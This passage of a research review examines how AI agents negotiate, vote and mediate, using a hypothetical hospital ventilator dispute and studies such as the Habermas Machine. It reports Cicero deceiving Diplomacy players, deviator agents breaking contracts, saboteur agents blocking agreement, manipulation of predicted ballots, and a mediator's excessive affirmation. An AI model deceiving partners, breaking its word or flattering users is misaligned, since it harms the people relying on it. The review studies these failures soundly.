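The higher success rates under the protocol are weak evidence in its favour. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreement. The software had missed them because it looked for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. In the third, an agent had attached "ACCEPT" to its own counter-offer. The smaller model's true success rate in conversation was therefore about 97 percent, which an earlier version of the software had measured as 70 percent. Nobody audited the larger model's two failures. With 30 trials, even the original gaps of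 two or three deals could be due to chance.

The audit also raises the estimate of the smaller model's average efficiency in free talk from 0.678 to about 0.73, assuming the two missed deals were about as good as the rest. Among completed deals, the unchecked protocol hardly improved the smaller model's efficiency, but it raised the larger model's from 0.761 to 0.835, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Even then, the larger model captured only about a third of what an equal split would waste in the basic version of the task. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that agents choose equal splits because they sound fair.

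The cause of the larger model's improvement is unclear. Formal offers require an agent to state an amount for each good, which may make trades between goods easier to notice. But the free-talk instructions deliberately left out any prompt to look for such trades. If the protocol's instructions included one, the improvement could come from that prompt rather than from the formal offers.

Checking the messages made the smaller model's results much more consistent. For the larger model, the drop in the standard deviation from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be due to chance, and average efficiency did not rise. A checker can only enforce rules that a program can test. It would stop P from making an offer after the deadline, but not from using a misleading argument in a valid message.

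The experiment also shows a practical drawback of free talk, which is that somebody has to decide whether the agents agreed and on what. A crude program got this wrong in two of the three cases it counted as failures. In a dispute about values, an agreement would usually be harder to recognise than "60 units of A and 40 units of B".

### Why a guarantee may not carry over to language models

Honest bidding was the best policy for both models in the auction, but only one of them bid honestly every time. The theorem behind the auction covers only which bid is best, so it doesn't predict how an agent will choose its bid.

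We can predict that an agent will bid honestly only if we assume that it wants the largest profit, recognises which bid achieves it, and reliably produces that bid. Training a language model doesn't necessarily give it any of these three properties. The experiment doesn't show which one was missing, but the erratic model's bids look more like noise than strategy. They averaged only 0.93 below its true value, with a standard deviation of 5.43, whereas an agent trying to get the item cheaply would probably have bid low more consistently.

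The auction also gave the erratic model no reason to correct itself, because a strategy-proof procedure does not penalise every false report, and none of the model's errors was large enough to lose it the item.

Some properties of a procedure hold whatever the agents do. The auctioneer's software always charges the second-highest bid, and a limit on turns always ends the talks. Other properties, including the guarantee that the item goes to the bidder who values it most, depend on honest reports.

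The median rule for choosing the lottery share has the same weakness. In the earlier example, honest reports of 10, 30 and 80 percent gave 30. If the model behind E mistakenly reports 20 instead of 80, the rule correctly selects the new median, 20, but this is further from what E wants and is not the median of the agents' real preferences. A message checker would not catch the mistake, because 20 is a valid report.

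Because the models differed, Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that if an organisation replaces its agent's model without testing how the new one negotiates, the incentives it relied on may stop working even though the protocol is unchanged. The hospital would have to repeat its tests whenever one of its three agents changed models.

### When everyone must give the same answer

In Albayaydh and Zhao's third task, as in the ventilator dispute, three parties had to choose among options that could not be divided. The agents had to share out five tasks, each with its own private costs. The best outcome was the assignment with the lowest total cost that passed a fairness check. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded, with an efficiency of 52.2 percent.

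We can learn little about free talk from this result, because the program gave the agents the same strict message format regardless of the condition being tested. The researchers also ran out of computing allowance before running the conditions labelled as structured. They kept no transcripts, so their explanation is an inference from the code. All three agents had to agree on the same assignment within six rounds, and there are 243 ways to divide five tasks among three agents. The rules specified the format of a valid message but gave the agents no method for converging on an assignment.

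Agents can fail to reach agreement even when they have no conflicting preferences. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents received random starting numbers between 0 and 50 and had to agree on one of them. The agents had no reason to prefer any of the numbers, so the experiment tests coordination without involving ethics or interests. In each round, every agent announced a number with a short justification, saw the others' announcements and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

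Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6 percent of games ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Success fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of sixteen. Most failures were timeouts. Warning Qwen3-14B that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, although there were none.

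Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. Even one saboteur made agreement collapse. The saboteurs mostly stopped the group from finishing and rarely caused it to adopt an invalid number. The experiment covered one family of small models and one sabotage strategy, so the rates may not apply to stronger models.

In the version without saboteurs, the agents could have agreed in one round by all adopting the lowest number announced, because they all see the same announcements. The rule would still produce agreement if a saboteur joined, but the saboteur could then supply the number. The hospital could use a rule like this when its agents don't care about the outcome, such as when deciding who speaks first. U, P and E would not accept it for the ventilators, because that choice matters to them.

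### Voting or consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways for a group to reach a decision. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, discussed factual and reasoning questions. These questions have correct answers, so the study does not test ethical disagreement.

Under the three consensus rules, the agents revised a shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agreed with it. Under the four voting rules, the agents could keep several answers under consideration while they talked for three rounds. Each agent then voted for one answer, ranked the answers, approved as many as it liked, or divided 25 points among them, depending on the rule. After a tie, they talked for another round and voted again.

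The table compares the average scores with those of one model that reasoned step by step on its own. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

| Test | One model alone | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
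| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Questions needing several steps (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. Consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on the three knowledge tests, which is not much larger than the variation between runs. Voting led by an average of 13.2 points on the three reasoning tests, but almost all of that lead came from the tests on reading comprehension and murder mysteries. On the third, StrategyQA, the two methods were practically equal.

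The voting agents also usually discussed each question for longer, so the decision rule was not the only difference. Consensus took an average of 1.42 rounds and voting took 3.38, but the voting agents were not allowed to vote any earlier. The paper presents this difference as a speed advantage for consensus, although the experiment's own rules largely created it. Longer discussion does not seem to explain voting's lead, because in a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds before the vote increased. However, nobody ran the same test on the two tasks where voting did much better.

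Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches errors because several agents have to check the same statement, while voting leaves room for different lines of reasoning. It isn't clear from either explanation whether consensus or voting would suit the ventilator dispute. P's rejection of rule X is not an error that further checking would correct.

The results for approval voting are more relevant. It produced no decision in 59 percent of cases because the agents tended to approve every answer, which created ties. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute this to the models' agreeableness, but agents in the ventilator dispute could cause the same problem without being agreeable. U, P and E all prefer each of the three rules to no agreement, so if each approved every acceptable option, X, Y and Z would tie with three votes each.

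The study also found that performance improved by up to 3.3 percent when each agent drafted an answer before seeing the others'. Drafting first should reduce the copying that made GPT's verdicts depend on when it spoke in the Reddit disputes. E's draft would record its preference for a lottery before U could influence E.

Different rules may explain why the consensus results appear to conflict with those of Berdoz and colleagues, whose agents often failed to agree in 50 rounds. Kaesberg's agents only had to endorse an answer that had already been proposed, whereas the agents in Berdoz's number game all announced numbers at the same time and had to end up on the same one. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favours putting one proposal at a time to the ventilator agents over waiting for all three to write the same text.

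Many systems combine such methods. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) puts the share of unanimous consensus at 20.6 percent and that of a judge who evaluates the arguments at 13.4 percent. In Auto-Arena, the debaters' arguments depend on training, but a committee of judges reaches the verdict by a fixed rule, majority vote.

### A voting threshold that tolerates one refusal

Unanimity lets any agent block a deal, so a designer might let a deal pass despite one refusal. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested such a rule in a game based on the one by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Five parties negotiated over projects with five issues and four options per issue, giving 1,024 possible deals. Each party had private scores and a minimum score it would accept, so the game again tests interests.

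Over 15 rounds, the parties took turns proposing a complete deal, and the others voted on it without seeing one another's votes. A deal needed the support of four of the five parties, including the proposer. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail. Every game had at least seven deals that met the minimum of all four honest parties, so they could always have reached an agreement without the saboteur.

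In the main setting, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 47.0 percent of games and those running on Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5 percent. The rule allows only one refusal, and the saboteur normally used it, so the honest parties had to be unanimous. Most failures were near misses, in which an honest party instructed to bargain hard rejected an acceptable deal, hoping for a better one. These parties usually knew who the saboteur was, but they noticed in only 0.8 percent of cases that its refusal made their own vote decisive.

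Sarker and colleagues tried to help the agents by giving them a memory of one another's behaviour. The same parties played 20 games in a row and updated a trust score for every other party after each game. In one version, the agents reported how often each party had behaved well or badly, and a fixed formula calculated the scores. In the main setting, agents using this version gave the saboteur the lowest score about nine times out of ten.

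The scores alone did not significantly increase agreement, but they helped when the agents also received advice on how to use them. The effect was clearest for Grok in a setting with one hard bargainer and three more flexible parties. The table gives the results for scores from the fixed formula, along with three comparisons.

| What the Grok agents received | Games ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| No scores or advice | 45.5% |
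| Advice, with the same neutral score for everyone | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Real scores, no advice | 35.5% |
| The scores formed without advice, replayed with advice | 66.0% |
| Real scores, with advice throughout | 68.5% |

Replaying the scores separates the effect of knowing whom to trust from the effect of knowing what to do about it. The scores carried the same information as before, but adding advice raised the agreement rate by 30.5 points. Advice without real information had a much smaller effect. The benefit also depended on the model. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok, but the advice did not significantly change Gemini's results.

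In a dispute about values, a trust score could penalise an agent for acting on its principles. The honest parties in the experiment could not directly tell sabotage from hard bargaining, and when they chose their own criteria for trust, they gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. If E rejected every rule that lacked a lottery because it thought such rules unjust, it would score well on consistency but badly on compromise. The others might then design deals that could pass without E's vote. That was the right response to a saboteur in the experiment, but in the hospital it could exclude a moral view that E was appointed to represent.

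The study also found that a guarantee based on consent can fail, because agents may accept deals that are worse for them than no agreement even when they can refuse. GPT-5.4 Mini, running without step-by-step reasoning or trust scores, reached agreement in 99.5 percent of games, and 67.8 percent of those agreements included a vote for a deal below the voter's own minimum. With reasoning, the share fell to 14.7 percent. Software could block such votes if the minimum were a number it could check, but P's reasons for finding a rule unacceptable may not take that form.

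### Mediators that the agents design

Researchers designed the procedures described so far. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents design part of the procedure themselves. Six language models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points, so the games test self-interest, not ethics.

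The researchers compared several mechanisms. In some games the agents met repeatedly, and in others they changed partners but could see records of past behaviour. With contracts, agents could agree to pay one another depending on what they did. With mediators, they could delegate their move to a program whose plan was public (an earlier section describes the theory). Each agent proposed a mediator, and the group chose one by approval voting, breaking ties at random. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winner.

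The design of the mediator depended on the models' training, while fixed rules controlled the selection and made the mediator keep to its plan. The random tie-break avoided the deadlock that approval voting caused in Kaesberg's experiment.

A mediator that always cooperates can be badly designed. Suppose three wards can each add spare ventilators to a shared pool, with the payoffs from one of the benchmark's games. If all contribute, each gets 1.5, and if none do, each gets 1. If only one ward holds back, it gets 2 and the others get 1 each. A mediator that contributes on behalf of every ward that delegates would give each ward a reason to withdraw, because withdrawing could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2. The conditional plan from the earlier two-ward example avoids this, because a ward that withdrew could get no more than 1.

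In two of the games, the models proposed mediators under which delegating was an equilibrium 80 to 89 percent of the time. The rate was about 22 percent lower in the other two, one of which was the game above. But not every agent has to design a good mediator, because the group needs only one good proposal and agents who can recognize it and choose it.

The next table gives the average payoff, where 0 percent means that everyone defects and 100 percent means that everyone cooperates. The last column shows what the researchers calculated would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best.

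| Mechanism | Average for all models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| New partners, detailed records | 22.7% | Not calculated |
| New partners, simple records | 32.1% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Mediator | 69.5% | 100% |
| Contract | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repeated play, detailed records, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. The first two, which rely on past behaviour, do so only if the chance that play will continue is high enough. The experimental results nevertheless ranged from 22.7 to 80.1 percent. The theorem does not guarantee that agents will find a cooperative equilibrium, and universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism because an agent gains nothing by cooperating alone.

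Scores varied as much between models as between mechanisms. With a mediator, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 86.8 percent and the older GPT-4o averaged 24.3 percent. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The near-perfect scores in the last column are for populations in which models that don't reliably choose their best option have become rare. Those scores were calculated from the recorded games, without retraining the models or testing new ones.

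Contracts did somewhat better than mediators, but they work only if players can transfer points, so they have the same drawback as payments in the ventilator dispute. Mediators avoid that drawback. However, the benchmark does not test how agents choose between cooperative outcomes that favour different parties, which U, P and E would still have to do.

### Keeping agreements in Diplomacy

A mediator that acts for the agents leaves them no chance to break their word. Two systems from 2022 show what can happen without that protection in Diplomacy, a board game that tests competing interests rather than ethics. Seven powers compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then write their moves in secret, and no rule makes them keep their promises.

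Meta's Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary language. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how one component planned moves for Cicero and its partners while a language model wrote messages that matched the plan. They trained the model to describe Cicero's intentions truthfully. In 40 online games, Cicero's average score was more than double that of its human opponents.

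Park, Goldstein and colleagues later examined Cicero's messages in *AI deception* (2024) and found that it had deceived other players. Playing France, it agreed with Germany on a plan against England, then promised England support in the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England believed the promise. It also broke alliances when they stopped being useful. Cicero was trained to send messages that matched its plan at the time, but nothing required its later plans to match what it had said. Such an agent can sincerely promise to cooperate, recalculate before the next move and attack without having told a deliberate lie, although the promise to England looks more calculated than that.

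In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind had pairs of agents negotiate through a fixed protocol instead of natural language. A contract restricted the moves that each agent could make, for example by ruling out attacks on the other. Agents that could make contracts did better than those that could not.

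These agents initially kept every contract because they were programmed to. The researchers then introduced deviators, which signed contracts and broke them when that benefited them. One type assumed that its partner would keep to the agreement and chose its own best moves in response. Deviators outperformed the honest agents, so although the protocol ensured that both sides knew what they had agreed to, it did not ensure that either would do it.

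Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract with them. Others also retaliated by choosing moves that would harm the contract breaker, even if they ended up somewhat worse off themselves. Retaliation greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts and made it worthwhile to keep most of them.

The two systems differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but they show what a formal contract adds. A program can detect a broken contract immediately, whereas someone had to read Cicero's conversations to find out what it had promised. If P accepted rule X and then operated the ventilators itself, the hospital could check each allocation against a precise agreement. But retaliation works in Diplomacy because the players meet again and care about losing territory. In a hospital, retaliation would mostly hurt the patients,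 so it would be safer to apply the agreed rule automatically than to let the agents punish one another.

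## Trials of AI mediators with human participants

Most of the experiments so far used language models as disputants, with goals or ethics that came from a prompt. People already hold values and can say afterwards whether an outcome represents them, so trials with people can test whether an AI mediator helps with real disagreements. These trials don't show how AI disputants would respond to the same mediator. U, P and E would not get tired or take offence, but they might approve almost any draft, as the language models in Kaesberg's experiment did under approval voting.

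### How the Habermas Machine works

The largest trials tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group to endorse. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues report experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five people discussed public questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion took about 15 minutes and followed these steps:

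1. Each participant writes a private opinion, which took 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model, the personalised reward model, uses each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings by Schulze's method, which the section on voting describes, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to obtain several statements.
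5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and Schulze's method picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

The participants never talk to one another. The next table separates what the rules fix from what depends on training or on the participants.

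| Part | Fixed by rule | Left to training or to people |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Number of drafts | A trained model decides what the drafts contain |
| Turns | One private opinion and one private critique each | People write what they like |
| Decision | Schulze's method in both votes | A trained model predicts the first set of rankings, and people supply the second |
| Binding | None: the winning statement commits nobody to anything | |

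The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on those participants' rankings. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

### What a vote on predicted rankings can guarantee

In step 4, Schulze's method is guaranteed to elect a statement that beats every other head-to-head, but only in the contests the reward model predicts. Suppose one draft proposes rule W, the compromise that beats each of the original ventilator rules by two votes to one. If the reward model wrongly predicts that P would rank W last, W appears to lose to both X and Z, and the method no longer has to select it. The guarantee from the real vote in step 5 covers only the few statements that survive step 4, so that vote can't correct the mistake if W isn't among them.

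The damage from errors depends on how divided the group is. Suppose the model predicts each person's preference between two drafts correctly 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. For a group of five, the predicted majority matches the real one with the following probabilities.

| Real preferences | Chance that the predicted majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 94% |
| 4 to 1 | 85% |
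| 3 to 2 | 65% |

Predicted ballots are therefore least reliable in close contests, where the counting rule matters most. In a larger group, independent errors would tend to cancel out, but not shared errors, such as the model overestimating how much everyone likes long statements.

The researchers wanted a voting rule that protects against clones, or near-copies of a draft. Formally, though, drafts count as clones only if every voter ranks them next to one another. A reward model might score two nearly identical drafts slightly differently and place a third between them, and then the guarantee would not apply.

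Predicted ballots also change how a participant could manipulate the vote. E cannot submit a false ranking in step 3, but it could write that anything short of a full lottery is unacceptable, hoping that the model would then rank the other drafts lower on E's predicted ballot. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, most of them members of the original team, acknowledge that the system assumes sincere opinions. They think the effects of strategic behaviour are hard to predict in such a complex system, but expect that some people could learn to manipulate it through repeated use.

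They also point out that giving every ballot equal weight does not make the vote fair if the model predicts some people's preferences better than others'. It might do worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest remedies such as letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking a follow-up question when the model is unsure. Corrected rankings would bring the first vote closer to a real one, but checking 16 drafts would take much of the time that prediction saves.

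Fairness also depends on the drafts. The system excluded exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts cover the range of opinion, whereas Fish and colleagues' procedure chooses a representative slate. If the drafting model never wrote a statement in favour of a lottery, E would have nothing to vote for, even if E's predicted ranking was accurate.

Despite these limits, when the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the predictions and the simulated vote contributed most to participants' endorsement of the statements. The specially trained reward model also did better than a much larger general-purpose model that relied on prompts alone.

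### Endorsement and agreement

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups, with 439 people in total. They randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. In each round, the other participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine, and they preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time.

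This is a modest lead over amateurs. The experiment had no critique round, so it did not test how well human mediators revise their work. The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators' (an average of 126 words, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. The paper's opening summary also claims an advantage in "perceived fairness", but the panel's ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the group's opinions or included the minority view.

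The critique round improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised winning statement to the initial winner 64 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the cohort. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored the critiques when writing some of the revised statements. The 50 groups in that experiment ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

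Participants also stated their own positions before and after the discussions. The researchers measured group agreement as the percentage of members on the more popular side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 3 to 2 scores 20 and a group split 4 to 1 scores 60. Across three main cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching sides to turn a 3 to 2 split into 4 to 1 adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

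Agreement did not rise among 372 other people who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. This suggests that the mediated procedure does more than expose people to other views. But these participants wrote no critiques and could not reply to one another, so the experiment does not compare the Habermas Machine with open conversation.

This effect may not require the machine's skill. The researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the cause may be caucus mediation, in which a mediator deals with each person privately before proposing something to the group. If so, agreement may depend more on this fixed procedure than on whether the mediator is a human or a trained model.

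### Whether minorities kept their influence

To estimate how much the statements reflected minority opinions, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and measured its position on a line from "agree" to "disagree". The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's average opinion were at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, the initial statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64.

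The critique round therefore gave the minority slightly more influence over the statement than its size alone would have. Participants' own positions, however, shifted toward the majority on balance, since the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

A single line from "agree" to "disagree" can also miss part of a dispute. A statement on ventilators that mentioned only the trade-off between saving lives and helping the worst off might fall between U and P but leave out E's case for a lottery. The measure is approximate even on yes-or-no questions, where the positions of written opinions on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with their writers' own ratings.

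The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. All groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement within groups rose as before, and there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change.

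A mediator that talks to every group could cause such shifts by favouring one side in its drafts. The researchers found no statistically significant link between how often the statements leaned towards one side and how many group members moved that way, and concluded that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the estimated link was positive and the test would miss bias in the choice of arguments. The assembly also had no comparison group with human mediators.

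### Objections to mediation by consensus statement

The main philosophical objection is that the system treats agreement as the goal of deliberation. Zaghouani (2026) reviews several critics in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. One, Volpe, argues that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Another, Palomo Hernández, argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for.

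Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, because people may endorse it as a fair account of a remaining disagreement. In their 2026 paper, they give the example of a statement that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another, which could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. This answers the charge that the system can only produce consensus. But the system selects statements by how highly people are likely to rank them, so it chooses a frank account of the disagreement only if participants prefer that to something more comfortable.

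Zaghouani proposes requiring each statement to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the unresolved conflict. Software would trace each clause to the opinions behind it, partly by removing an opinion and regenerating the clause to see what changes. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and people would have the final say. The design uses rules for some of what would otherwise be left to training, and it would give E a way to object if a statement dropped the lottery. Zaghouani has not yet tested it with people.

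Another objection is that participants in private mediation never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the computing magazine CACM, argues that AI should enhance the human and relational side of deliberation. The 2026 paper accepts that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, but notes that it also frees them from pressure to say what others want to hear. It says that whether a proposal can last without those relationships is an open empirical question. The answer probably matters less for AI agents, unless the people they represent have to live with the decision.

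Defenders of AI mediation also appeal to scale. The 2026 paper describes a hypothetical discussion among 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in groups of ten, and then combine the results. People could inspect each stage, but a view held by one person at every table could vanish from all 100 statements at the first stage, even though 100 people held it. Participants' time is another limit, because people must still read, write and return as a discussion evolves (*Habermolt*, 2026).

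The trials also had no real stakes, since nobody had to act on the statements. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish processes that only inform whoever holds power from those with binding results. The Habermas Machine has been tested only without binding results, which is the easier case. The 2026 paper raises the question of whether people would take part in good faith if a real decision depended on the result.

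### Mediating a heated dispute

A mediator can instead leave people to talk to each other and step in when needed. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of an early version of this idea. During divisive political chats, an AI assistant suggested rewordings of one participant's messages, which that participant could accept, change or ignore. The other participant then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy.

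In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators in a dispute that ended with a deal or a walkout. A buyer has received the wrong basketball jersey and wants a refund, while the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over the refund, both reviews and apologies.

The researchers analysed 164 disputes in which a human played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of them, novices recruited online mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. The parties took turns to write, and after eight messages either could propose a deal or walk away. Both kinds of mediator received the same guidance, saw both sides' priorities and could step in after any message. The AI mediator used one model to rate the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and a larger model to write a message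 when the rating was above 7. The rules of the dispute were therefore the same with either kind of mediator, and the main difference was the mediator's judgement.

The AI stepped in slightly more often than the novices, 7.1 times per dispute compared with 6.2. It suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, and the novices did so at 7 percent of theirs. The novices' suggestions included vague appeals for both sides to compromise.

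The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rate the emotion in the sellers' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Average negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them, but did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages. Because tempers might cool on their own after a heated moment, the researchers also checked the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. They found no significant fall there either.

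This is reasonable evidence that the AI made sellers' messages calmer, but GPT-4.1's emotion ratings are rough. Its anger scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, while its sadness and fear scores, which also counted as negative emotion, correlated at only 0.10 and 0.03.

The evidence for better deals is weaker. Each seller divided 100 points among the four issues, and the buyer gave 57 of its points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. Suppose a seller gives 60 points to having that review removed and 20 to avoiding a refund. If the buyer gets a full refund and removes the review, the two sides together gain 117 points on these issues. If there is no refund and the review stays, they gain 34.

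Hale and Gratch expected the AI to have a larger advantage over human mediators when the parties' priorities differed in this way. The effect on joint points fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). It was significant for sellers' points but not for buyers'. The analysis also left out disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show whether the AI produced better deals than no mediation. The phrase "create value" in the paper's title is therefore an optimistic reading of these results.

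Mediation also did not clearly make agreement more likely. The parties failed to agree in 47 percent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 percent without a mediator and 58 percent with a human mediator, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

More than half of the disputes ended without a deal, although every possible deal was individually rational by the points. No deal could score below zero, and walking away scored zero and ruled out a bonus for the seller. In a sample dialogue, the seller offers a full refund for the returned jersey, then refuses to deal with "customers like this". People will evidently give up points over a perceived wrong, and a table of scores may not capture that motive. The failure rate may be unusually high, however, because only about one in five disputes fails when people play both roles in this scenario.

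### Preparing one side before the talks

Mediators often meet each party privately before a negotiation to find out what they want and where they could compromise. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, automated this stage for a dispute between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each participant spent 8 to 10 minutes preparing to negotiate with two fictional roommates, but the negotiation itself never took place.

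Their system has four modules, all running on GPT-4o. One predicts the person's priorities and emotional state. Another leads the conversation through eight phases, including trade-offs and the roommates' point of view. A critic checks each message before the person sees it and can reject it, for example if it contains more than one question. The last module writes a report for a human mediator. The order of these steps is fixed, but the predictions, questions and criticisms depend on the model's training.

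The first study compared 20 people who used this system with 18 who talked to a professional human mediator. The second tested a revised version on 22 people. The table shows average changes on a five-point scale and how often the mediators' messages affirmed what the person had said.

| Measure | First AI version | Human mediators | Revised AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | +0.67 | +0.64 | +0.41 (not significant) |
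| Confidence in a good outcome for all | +0.80 | +0.73 | +0.41 (not significant) |
| Confidence in negotiating | +0.34 (not significant) | +0.91 | +0.73 |
| Importance of the disputed issues | +0.20 | −0.36 | Not reported |
| Affirming messages | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |

People trusted the first version as much as the human mediators. But those who used it came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human mediator became more flexible. Bergen and Kraus suspect that the AI's frequent affirmation made people more attached to their demands. In the ventilator dispute, a mediator that kept praising E's commitment to a lottery could make E less willing to accept rule W, even if E left the meeting feeling well prepared.

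The critic rejected only 2.6 percent of messages in the first study. A single encouraging message can be reasonable, so a check on individual messages misses the effect of many in a row. For the second study, the researchers told the dialogue module to affirm less and question more, and made the critic stricter. The critic then intervened on 22.2 percent of messages, and affirmation fell below the human rate. The researchers made both changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

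Each module in the pipeline has its own task, which makes some faults easier to find and correct than they would be in one long prompt. The prediction module's average error in estimating people's preferences was also about a third smaller than the human mediators'. But neither study tested GPT-4o in open conversation without the other modules. The trial therefore shows that a structured system can match human mediators on short-term questionnaires in a small sample, but it doesn't show that the structure was responsible.

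### What the participants could do

The trials gave people different kinds of freedom, and the researchers measured success differently in each.

| Trial | What people could do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Write, rank and criticise in private, but not reply to one another | Endorsement of statements and agreement on an issue |
| Argyle and colleagues | Chat openly and ignore the AI's suggestions | Quality of the conversation, tolerance and policy positions |
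| Hale and Gratch | Bargain in turns, accept a deal or walk away | Emotion, walkouts and points |
| Bergen and Kraus | Talk privately to a mediator, with no negotiation afterwards | Trust, confidence and accuracy of predictions |

A mediator can succeed on one measure and fail on another. U, P and E could all endorse a statement that rationing should save lives, protect the worst off and treat people equally, and still have no rule for allocating the ventilators. Of these trials, only Hale and Gratch's could detect a deal that wasted possible gains, because only they scored the outcomes against each party's priorities.

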